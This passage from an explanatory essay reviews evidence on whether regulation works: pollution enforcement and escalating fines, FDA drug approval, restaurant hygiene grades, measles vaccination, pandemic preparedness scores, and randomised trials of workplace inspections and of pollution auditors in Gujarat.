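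Shapiro and Walker then built an economic model to find out why production had become cleaner. The model treats all environmental rules as a single tax on pollution. They calculated how high this tax must have been for firms to pollute as much as they did, and found that it roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008. They also used the model to change one factor at a time. If only foreign competition had changed after 1990, nitrogen oxide emissions would have fallen by about 5 percent. Changes in American productivity alone would have made almost no difference by 2008. Tighter regulation alone would have produced most of the actual fall, and a 2015 version of the study put regulation's share at 75 percent or more.

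The weakness of this method is that the researchers can't observe the tax and must infer it largely from the pollution itself. If clean equipment became cheaper for some reason that the model omits, they would mistake the effect on pollution for an effect of regulation. To check for this, they estimated the implied tax on carbon dioxide, which the government barely regulated at the time. If factories had simply become more efficient, they should have emitted less carbon dioxide too, and the implied tax on it should have risen, but it hardly changed. This makes regulation the most plausible main cause of the decline in pollution, but the estimate of its exact share depends on the model in a way that a comparison of similar counties would not.

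### Cleaner rivers at a high price

The Clean Water Act of 1972 limited what factories could discharge and gave cities money to build and improve sewage works. In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, Keiser and Shapiro compared rivers upstream and downstream of the sewage works, before and after the grants arrived, and found that the grants made rivers cleaner. Between 1972 and 2001, the share of American waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points, partly because of the grants.

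The 2017 version of the study reports that water pollution was falling even faster before 1972 than after, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the Clean Water Act too much credit. Spending under the Act's grants came to about $650 billion, and making one mile of river fit for fishing for a year cost around $1.5 million. Keiser and Shapiro used house prices to estimate what the cleaner water was worth to people nearby, and the estimated gains were smaller than the cost of the grants.

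House prices leave out the benefits to visitors who come to fish or swim, and any health benefits that buyers don't know about, so the result does not prove that the grants were a waste. The programme did reduce the harm it targeted, but it may still have cost more than it was worth. The result is little evidence about the Act's limits on factories, which the study did not evaluate in the same way.

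### Inspections and fines under the same rule

Shimshack (2014) writes in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* that environmental laws are "largely nonbinding guidance" without monitoring and enforcement. If he is right, every estimate above depends on how well officials enforced the rules at the time, and a rule that worked in 1978 could stop working if enforcement weakened, even if no one repealed it.

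Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that inspections and penalties reduce later violations, both at the plants that receive them and at others. They also found that enforcement reduces emissions. This is stronger evidence that enforcement prevents harm than a fall in violations is, because a plant can reduce its violations just by filing its reports on time.

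Fining one plant can also reduce violations at others. Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005) is the source of the earlier finding that one fine cut paper mills' violations across a state by about two-thirds. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mills in the same state mostly answer to the same officials, so a fine against one shows the others that the officials are prepared to act. Suppose a state has ten mills with three violations a year each, and a fine reduces this to one each. The fine has prevented 20 violations, but only two at the mill that was fined, so a researcher who followed only that mill would miss 90 percent of the benefit.

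In *Enforcement and over-compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that even mills already well within their limits cut their discharges after a fine elsewhere in the state. Discharges vary with the weather, the equipment and the product, so a mill that usually stays below its limit may still exceed it on a bad day. It makes sense to keep a wider margin when a fine seems more likely. Becker's condition would not predict these cuts, since it treats a mill within its limits as having nothing to be punished for.

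Officials choose when to fine a mill, so these are not strictly natural experiments. A fine may be part of a wider crackdown, with more visits and sterner warnings for every mill, and the other mills may be responding to all of it. The estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of the rest of the crackdown. This matters less for judging whether enforcement works than for estimating how much one more fine would achieve. The Indian trial described later avoids the problem by choosing at random which plants receive extra inspections.

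### Why firms comply when fines are rare

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) notes that regulators inspected most American plants infrequently, seldom fined the violators they caught, and kept the fines small. Under Becker's condition, most firms should have ignored the rules, yet they seemed to comply most of the time.

Harrington's answer was that regulators treat firms differently according to their record. In his model, officials place firms with clean records in a group that they treat leniently. If they catch a firm in a violation, they move it to a second group with more frequent inspections and heavier fines. The firm can return to the lenient group only by complying.

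Suppose that complying costs a firm $100,000 a year, while violating in the strict group costs it an average of $60,000 a year in fines. If it had no way out of the strict group, it would save $40,000 a year by violating. But suppose that two years of compliance return it to the lenient group, where it can violate freely for an average of two years before an inspector catches it. It then spends $200,000 every four years, or $50,000 a year, which is less than the $60,000 it would pay by staying in the strict group and violating. So the firm complies half the time even though the expected fine is always lower than the cost of complying, and it never pays a fine because it violates only when it is in the lenient group.

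If the firm doesn't mind whether it pays now or later, this strategy is worthwhile as long as

share of time spent complying × cost of complying < expected fine in the strict group.

In the example, the regulator could get the firm to comply at most 60 percent of the time. The model therefore explains well why fines are rare, but not why firms comply nearly all the time when fines are small. Getting 90 percent compliance would require an expected fine in the strict group of at least 90 percent of the cost of complying.

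Fines alone cannot explain why firms appear to comply. Some may just not have been caught, and others may have found compliance cheap. Being in trouble with a regulator also costs more than the fine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), enforcement cases in fiscal 2011 led to $168 million in fines but also required companies to spend about $19 billion on controlling pollution, more than 100 times as much. The law already required much of this spending, so that part was not an extra punishment, but it took away the savings that had made the violations attractive. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review by Shimshack and James Alm, concludes that deterrence is important but cannot explain all of the compliance that researchers observe.

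The EPA uses a version of Harrington's scheme for air pollution. It designates plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", which face closer scrutiny and larger fines until they resolve the violations. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated the effect of this in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). They used records of plants' violations, fines and investments to work out how costly it was for a plant to install pollution controls, pay a fine, or be on the priority list. When they simulated a system in which fines did not depend on a plant's history but added up to the same total, pollution damage more than doubled.

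A flat system does worse because it spreads the same total in fines across all violators. Plants with a single lapse pay more than they need to, while plants that put off an expensive repair year after year pay too little to make them do it. Escalation reserves the heavy penalties for plants that delay, and most will make the repair before they reach that point. This result comes from a simulation that assumes managers consider how another violation would affect their status. Many managers in the survey described earlier could not remember the size of other companies' fines, so they may not plan so carefully, though they could still want to get off a list of violators without knowing the exact fine.

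Escalation also depends on the agency carrying out its threat, and the EPA has recently taken no action against most plants with long-standing high priority violations. If plants learn that being listed as a high priority violator has no consequences, they lose their reason to avoid it, and the agency could lose most of the benefit of escalation even if its rules and fines stay the same.

### When the EPA relaxed enforcement

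The EPA temporarily relaxed enforcement in the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 26, 2020, it announced that it did not expect to penalise firms for missing routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. The policy ended in August. *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) compares counties with many factories on the EPA's register of toxic releases with counties that had few. After the announcement, fine particle pollution rose in the counties with many factories relative to the others.

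The EPA had not suspended its limits on emissions. If the policy caused the increase, then the requirement to measure and report pollution must itself have been reducing it, as Zou's findings on unmonitored days would suggest. But it is hard to show that the policy was the cause, because the pandemic cut traffic and production sharply in the same weeks, by different amounts in different places. If factories kept running while office workers stayed at home, air in industrial counties would have become dirtier relative to other places even if every plant had obeyed the rules.

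The fall in EPA lawsuits since January 2025 offers a better test because no pandemic coincided with it, but no one appears to have published a study of its effect on emissions yet. Shimshack and Ward found that more than half of a fine's effect on paper mills had worn off by the second year. If the effect fades as quickly for other polluters, emissions should already be rising in the states where the EPA has stopped suing, unless state regulators have taken its place.

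## The record on medicines, food and epidemics

Researchers can rarely study medicines by comparing places, as they do with pollution, because the FDA approves or refuses a drug for the whole country at once. Restaurant inspection and vaccination rules vary more from place to place, but disease outbreaks are so irregular that these comparisons can easily mislead.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

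The FDA's most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the American market. Around 1960, doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness, before anyone knew that it could damage a fetus. Thousands of women who took it gave birth to children with missing or shortened limbs. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. Late in 1961, doctors abroad connected the drug with the deformities, and the company dropped its application. It had already given samples to American doctors, so the United States had some victims, but far fewer than West Germany.

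The birth defects in countries that sold thalidomide show fairly clearly what would have happened if the FDA had approved it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was withholding approval before anyone had linked the drug to deformities, at first because the safety data were inadequate and later also because of reports of nerve damage in adults. This suggests that an agency able to demand evidence before a product goes on sale can prevent harms it has not foreseen. But this is a single case, and it depended on an unusually stubborn reviewer.

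Kelsey was applying a 1938 law that required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the disaster, Congress also required them to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it off the market. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether the requirement did more good than harm.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients lost far more from the drugs the 1962 law kept off the market than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. Companies introduced an average of about 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman found little sign that the later drugs were better than earlier ones, as they should have been if the law had mainly kept out useless products.

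McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged Peltzman's study in a comment that shares its title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman inferred how much drugs were worth from what people bought, but patients and doctors often cannot tell whether a drug has helped, because many illnesses improve on their own. This is the main reason for requiring trials. A count of new drugs also gives a slightly altered sedative the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease.

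New drugs might also have become scarcer without the law, if researchers had already made the easiest discoveries or if thalidomide had made companies more careful. To check this, economists later compared the American industry with the British one, which was more lightly regulated. Research productivity fell in both countries but fell more in the United States, so the law probably explains part of the American decline. By one estimate, developing a drug in 1976 cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, while overall prices had not quite doubled.

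### Two errors, one of them hard to see

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or refusing a good one. Demanding more evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

A simple calculation shows how to weigh them. Let p be the probability that a new drug is dangerous, H the number of deaths it would cause in a year if it is, and B the number it would prevent in a year if it is safe. Assume that one more year of trials would settle the question, and that a year of ordinary use would settle it too. Waiting then saves lives on average only if

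p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If a drug has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and would kill 20,000 people if dangerous but save 5,000 if safe, then waiting avoids an expected 2,000 deaths but allows an expected 4,500 that the drug would have prevented. The agency should approve the drug despite the risk of catastrophe.

If an official approved the drug without waiting and it proved unsafe, 20,000 people would die from a known cause, and the official would face grieving families and a congressional hearing. If the official waited and the drug proved safe, 5,000 people would die of the disease they already had, and few of their relatives would know that a treatment had been under review. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long. This bias weakens when patients organise. In the 1980s, people with AIDS protested against the FDA's delays and helped bring about faster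 approval for drugs against serious diseases.

### Safety problems after approval

In 1992 Congress tried to reduce delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies help pay for reviews and the FDA works to deadlines. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined the effect on safety. Drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns, Carpenter said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008). They were also two to seven times more likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

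According to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, the FDA disputed the finding. Another possible explanation, besides haste, is that difficult drugs take longest to review, so those approved at the last moment were riskier from the start. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved soon after a missed deadline should have had at least as many problems. But few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so any such comparison rests on a small number of cases.

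In 2017, Downing and colleagues studied all the new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of them later needed significant safety action, most often a new black box warning. Downing's team also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. This supports Carpenter's result but doesn't establish whether haste was the cause.

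The FDA can approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and require further trials afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, or 69 percent, typically about two years after approval. These actions include ordinary additions to the label. Black box warnings, public safety alerts and safety withdrawals affected at most 12 drugs, or 23 percent, and only two left the market for safety reasons.

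Some of these warnings concern side effects that were too rare for trials to detect before approval, so a later warning does not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including even one such case, and doctors might not recognise the drug as the cause. Testing it on 30,000 people would raise the chance to 95 percent but would keep the drug from other patients for longer.

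These figures cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they don't measure how much harm it prevents. Most of that harm would have come from drugs that it refused, or that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal. Researchers usually cannot tell how dangerous those drugs would have been, since few went on sale anywhere.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Local health departments, not the FDA, inspect most American restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade (A, B or C) to help customers avoid dirty ones. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness then fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California. The result became a standard example of how a little information can make firms behave better.

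*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found that the result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When the researchers applied the original method to those counties, it estimated the same benefit there as in Los Angeles.

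Suppose that Los Angeles and a neighbouring county each normally have 100 admissions a month, and an outbreak raises both to 125 before they return to normal. A northern county has 100 throughout. Comparing Los Angeles with the northern county would suggest that Los Angeles prevented a fifth of its admissions, but comparing it with the neighbouring county would suggest that it prevented none, because admissions fell equally in both.

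In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but found much the same pattern. The fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation for this than the possibility that grading also led restaurants in nearby counties to improve, which would hide its effect. For that to be the reason, the improvement would have to be about as large in places without the new grades as in Los Angeles.

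The data cannot show that the grades failed, either. A handful of outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a few years without a large one can make a policy look successful. Ho and colleagues found that methods strict enough to avoid such false positives would also miss substantial effects. Los Angeles inspected its restaurants before and after 1998, so even a firm finding that grades made no difference would not mean inspections are useless.

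Inspectors' scores are a poor substitute for data on illness, because grades give restaurants a reason to press for leniency. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious weaknesses in how restaurant grading works. A Transparency Policy Project page describes Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. If nearly every restaurant has an A, customers learn little from the grade. The page still presents falls in illness of 13 to 20 percent as an established benefit of grading.

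### Measles and vaccination requirements

Measles shows more clearly what routine prevention can achieve. Before the vaccine, measles put an estimated 48,000 Americans in hospital each year and killed 400 to 500, according to the CDC (2026). Two doses of the vaccine are 97 percent effective. By 2000 the disease had stopped circulating continuously in the United States, and later outbreaks started with travellers who caught it abroad.

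The CDC recommends the measles vaccine, but the states decide whether children need it to attend school and how easily parents can opt out. These requirements can reduce measles only if they persuade or compel more parents to vaccinate. California ended exemptions based on personal belief after an outbreak in 2014 and 2015, and the share of kindergartners who were vaccinated rose. The state also tightened its handling of children with incomplete records around the same time, so the new law may not account for the whole rise.

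Nationally, by contrast, coverage has fallen. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2 percent of kindergartners had received the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. By 2025–26 the figure was 92.4 percent, according to Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*.

| Year | Confirmed US measles cases |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,274 |
| 2020 | 13 |
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 121 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 285 |
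| 2025 | 2,289 |
| 2026 (to December 3) | 6,943 |

The 2026 measles total is the highest since 1991, and almost two-thirds of the cases came after early August. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) adds that 775 patients were hospitalized and 97 percent of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. The CDC counts 12 deaths, while state health departments count at least 15, and officials are still working on a common definition.

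On November 17 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. A country loses this status when the same strain has spread continuously for at least 12 months. PAHO (2026) blamed gaps in vaccination and called for better surveillance. Canada had lost its status a year earlier (PAHO, *Measles in the Americas*, 2026), so US policy cannot be the only cause of the region's resurgence.

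A fall of less than three percentage points in coverage may seem too small to matter. But an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average, and measles is so contagious that vaccination only just keeps this number below one. Suppose that a patient would infect 12 people if nobody were immune, a figure at the low end of the usual estimates. With a vaccine that is 97 percent effective,

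new infections per patient = 12 × (1 − 0.97 × coverage).

At 95.2 percent coverage the result is 0.92, and at 92.4 percent it is 1.24. After ten rounds of infection, 100 cases would shrink to about 43 per round at the higher coverage and grow to nearly 900 at the lower. The calculation assumes that the whole country mixes evenly and has the same coverage as its kindergartners, but unvaccinated people tend to live near one another. A high national average therefore offers little protection to places where they cluster, such as the county that accounts for most of Minnesota's 245 cases.

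It is harder to say how much of this the CDC could have prevented. Early in 2026 its principal deputy director, Ralph Abraham, called the loss of elimination status the "cost of doing business" and stressed personal freedom, according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026). This attitude may have weakened the response, but nearly all of the national fall in coverage had happened by the 2024–25 school year. Outbreaks can also persuade parents to vaccinate. During New Mexico's 99-case outbreak in 2025, vaccinations rose by 55 percent, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). Health officials were promoting the vaccine at the time, so the increase could have come from their campaign, fear of the disease, or both.

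### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Before COVID-19, experts had tried to measure how well countries would handle an epidemic. The Global Health Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100 on areas such as disease surveillance, laboratories and hospitals. The World Health Organization runs a voluntary assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, to help governments find gaps. The United States had the highest score on the index in 2019, but its response to COVID-19 was slow and confused, and the CDC's test kits were faulty.

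Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested the scores against outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021. They first estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with average income, altitude, population density and seasonal conditions. For deaths per infection, they also adjusted for age, obesity, smoking and other health risks. Then they compared the adjusted rates with 28 features of each country, one at a time. Testing so many features will turn up some relationships by chance, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 ÷ 28, or about 0.0018.

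Neither preparedness measure was related to infections or to deaths per infection. The separate scores for preventing, detecting and responding to disease were also unrelated to either outcome, as were measures of healthcare capacity. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented 40 percent of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 percent. Trust had no clear relation to deaths per infection, which depended heavily on age.

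Trust could matter, because distancing and vaccination depend on people's cooperation, and more trusting countries did vaccinate more of their population. But researchers conducted some of the trust surveys during the pandemic, when people may have lost trust because their government was doing badly. Low trust also tends to accompany corruption and inequality, and the study did not separate their effects. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes.

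The finding on preparedness has attracted more criticism, because countries with good surveillance find more of their cases and so look worse. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that rich countries reported 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported 9 percent. After correcting for underreporting, they found that a 10 percent higher score on the index went with 13.5 percent fewer infections in the first 100 days of a country's epidemic and 9 percent fewer in the first 300.

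Incomplete reporting cannot by itself explain why the two studies disagree, because Bollyky and colleagues corrected for it too, using estimates from the same institute. They also adjusted for more characteristics, followed countries into the period of mass vaccination and set a stricter test of significance. Both studies rely on modelled estimates of infections and deaths in countries with poor records, so some of the patterns may come from the modellers' assumptions. The critics also have a stake in the answer, because researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, co-wrote both the critics' paper and an earlier one that favoured the index, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*.

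The relationship between countries' preparedness scores and their COVID-19 deaths can reverse depending on the dates chosen. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the United Kingdom and the larger European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). This relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus reached some well-prepared countries early, and vaccines later helped those that could buy and deliver them.

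Wealth also complicates the comparison because rich countries score higher and can protect their people in ways the index doesn't measure. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) in 2020 and 2021. The relationship weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, which suggests that the index partly measures general prosperity and good government. But each group contained few countries, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from preparedness.

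Together, these studies make it unlikely that the scores strongly predicted how countries would fare, but they do not rule out a moderate benefit. The scores mostly measure what a country has, such as laboratories and plans, and a government can use excellent laboratories badly.

### Why the records differ

The effect of officials' hesitation depends on what happens while they wait. Caution led Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors to keep gathering evidence. The same caution in a drug reviewer would keep dangerous products away from patients, and useful ones too, because a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. In an epidemic, the disease spreads while officials hesitate. If infections double twice a week, a three-week delay multiplies them by 64, and the evidence that would justify drastic action may arrive only after the best time to act.

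Agencies also differ in how many people they must influence. The FDA deals with a company that wants approval to sell a drug and will pay for years of trials to get it, whether or not the public remembers thalidomide. A health department has to change what thousands of restaurants do every day, between inspections. Vaccination depends on millions of parents, who may see less reason for it the longer the disease stays away, so a successful programme can weaken the support it needs.

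Some of the contrast may come from the evidence itself. Thalidomide is a vivid example of the benefits of drug approval, but the patients who died waiting for other drugs are much harder to count. Foodborne outbreaks are too irregular to reveal a moderate improvement in restaurant hygiene. Researchers could compare 177 countries during COVID-19, but they were observing a single pandemic, and the virus mainly killed old people. The same countries might have ranked very differently in a pandemic that mainly killed children.

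## Randomised trials of inspectors and auditors

Inspections are easier to study than outbreaks because an agency can randomly choose which eligible firms to inspect and later compare them with those it didn't inspect. Few agencies have done this. The most informative trials concern workplace safety in the United States and factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Choosing which sites to inspect by lottery removes two opposite biases. Agencies normally inspect the worst sites, which can make inspections look useless or harmful. Comparing a site with its own past can make inspections look too effective. Suppose a factory that usually has five injuries a year has ten in one year, which prompts an inspection. Injuries will probably return to about five the next year whatever the inspector does, so the inspection will appear to have halved them. With a lottery, bad sites and bad years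 are about equally common in the inspected and uninspected groups. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the inspections are the likely cause. This comparison still misses much of general deterrence, because firms that aren't inspected may become more careful too.

### Lotteries for workplace safety

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, mostly inspects after a complaint or an accident, but a 1993 mandate required it to inspect some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that were randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Over the next four years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injury claims than the others, and their claims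 cost 26 percent less in total. Harvard Business School's *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012) puts the average saving at $355,000 per inspected firm.

The researchers measured injuries by counting claims on workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. They avoided the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator, because firms tend to fill these in more thoroughly after an inspection, which can make it look as if inspections cause injuries. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections also had no discernible effect on firms' employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or survival. The study had only 409 workplaces in each group, so it could have missed a small effect on jobs.

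The same three researchers later studied a much larger lottery run by OSHA, the federal agency, which Arnold Ventures summarises in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. OSHA used the lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with injury rates two to four times the national average. The study covers 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the year of the lottery and the next three, the workplaces OSHA picked had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it didn't pick. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it picked, so the effect of an inspection was about 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers paid to fix hazards.

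This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate is probably a little low, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces it had not picked. The injury figures also came from OSHA's data, so fuller record-keeping after a visit may have hidden some of the benefit. But chance has less influence on a study of this size, and the California figure may be somewhat too high.

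Both estimates are well below an older one that did not use a lottery. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that injuries fell by 22 percent in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. The study corrected statistically for lasting differences between plants and for the tendency of injuries to attract inspectors. Even if those corrections worked perfectly, the figure would not describe a typical inspection, because inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, and those plants have the most to fix.

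The same problem makes it hard to tell whether an inspection needs a penalty to work. A review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of them does. This may be because firms respond to punishment, or because inspectors mostly withhold penalties where there is little to improve. No study has tested this by randomly assigning fines among violators.

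Cochrane, best known for reviewing medical research, was more sceptical in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013). Its reviewers found 23 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and rated the evidence as low to very low quality. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, though the size of the reduction is uncertain, as is the effect of fines. They also concluded that longer or more frequent inspections probably do not improve compliance. In interviews, workers doubted that inspections did much, because visits were rare and employers could fix a problem just long enough to mislead the inspector.

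The federal lottery study, which came out after the review, strengthens the case that inspections work but suggests that the benefit is modest. A random inspection of a dangerous American workplace probably prevents between 4 and 10 percent of injuries over the next few years.

### Auditors who work for the factory

In Gujarat, researchers ran randomised trials of auditors as well as inspectors. The state's High Court had created a system of private pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

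The rules barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the GPCB could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time), and factories reported paying an average of 24,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The GPCB trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished because the regulator was not using them.

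*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the GPCB in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to new rules.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
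|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, usually within weeks |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From 2010, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

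Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had some factories under the usual system re-checked without notice. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also looked invented, since almost three-quarters of them were just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

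Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some of this gap may reflect a real but temporary cut in pollution, like the cleaner air that Zou found on monitored days in the United States. False reports of compliance were about 80 percent less common under the new rules. Announced visits cannot explain that difference, because factories under the new rules also knew the dates. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

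About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the GPCB punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a factory was less than 50 percent over a limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. In terms of Becker's condition, honest audits raised the chance of detection for every factory, but only the worst polluters faced a penalty large enough to deter them.

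A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They prefer the larger figure because those factories had long records of violations and high readings for other pollutants too, so the readings were probably genuine.

The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because each factory got either all of it or none. The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately and expected them to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

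Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when this pay began. There was no such jump at factories under the old rules. This suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting pollution in the first year and that paying for accuracy reduced this, although something else could have changed at the same time.

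### Doubling the number of inspections

The GPCB also let the researchers test its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, but compliance barely rose.

The explanation is that the GPCB was already targeting its inspections, while the extra visits were random. When officials chose where to go, they visited half of the factories less than once a year, but a factory they expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. The extra random visits went mostly to factories that exceeded the limit by too little to face a serious penalty. If 5 factories in 100 pollute enough to risk closure, 20 random visits will reach one of them on average, while officials who know roughly where to look might reach four with the same number of visits.

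The researchers modelled the inspections to estimate how much this mattered, and calculated that the visits officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), used data on 10,000 dealings between factories and the regulator and estimated that an average extra inspection cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary one.

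The trial measured what random visits add once officials have already visited the factories they suspect most, so it does not show that the GPCB's inspections were useless. Inspection lotteries in general may understate what an agency's usual inspections achieve, because the random selection that makes the comparison fair also sends inspectors to places they would not normally choose.

Officials chose which factories to inspect better than a lottery would have, but Duflo and colleagues found that the GPCB knew little about how much most factories polluted. They estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

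### Continuous monitoring and automatic fines in Surat

In an earlier trial in Gujarat, installing monitors in factory chimneys did not by itself reduce emissions. Officials could use the readings to decide where to send an inspector, but the law allowed them to penalise a factory only on the basis of a sample taken in person.

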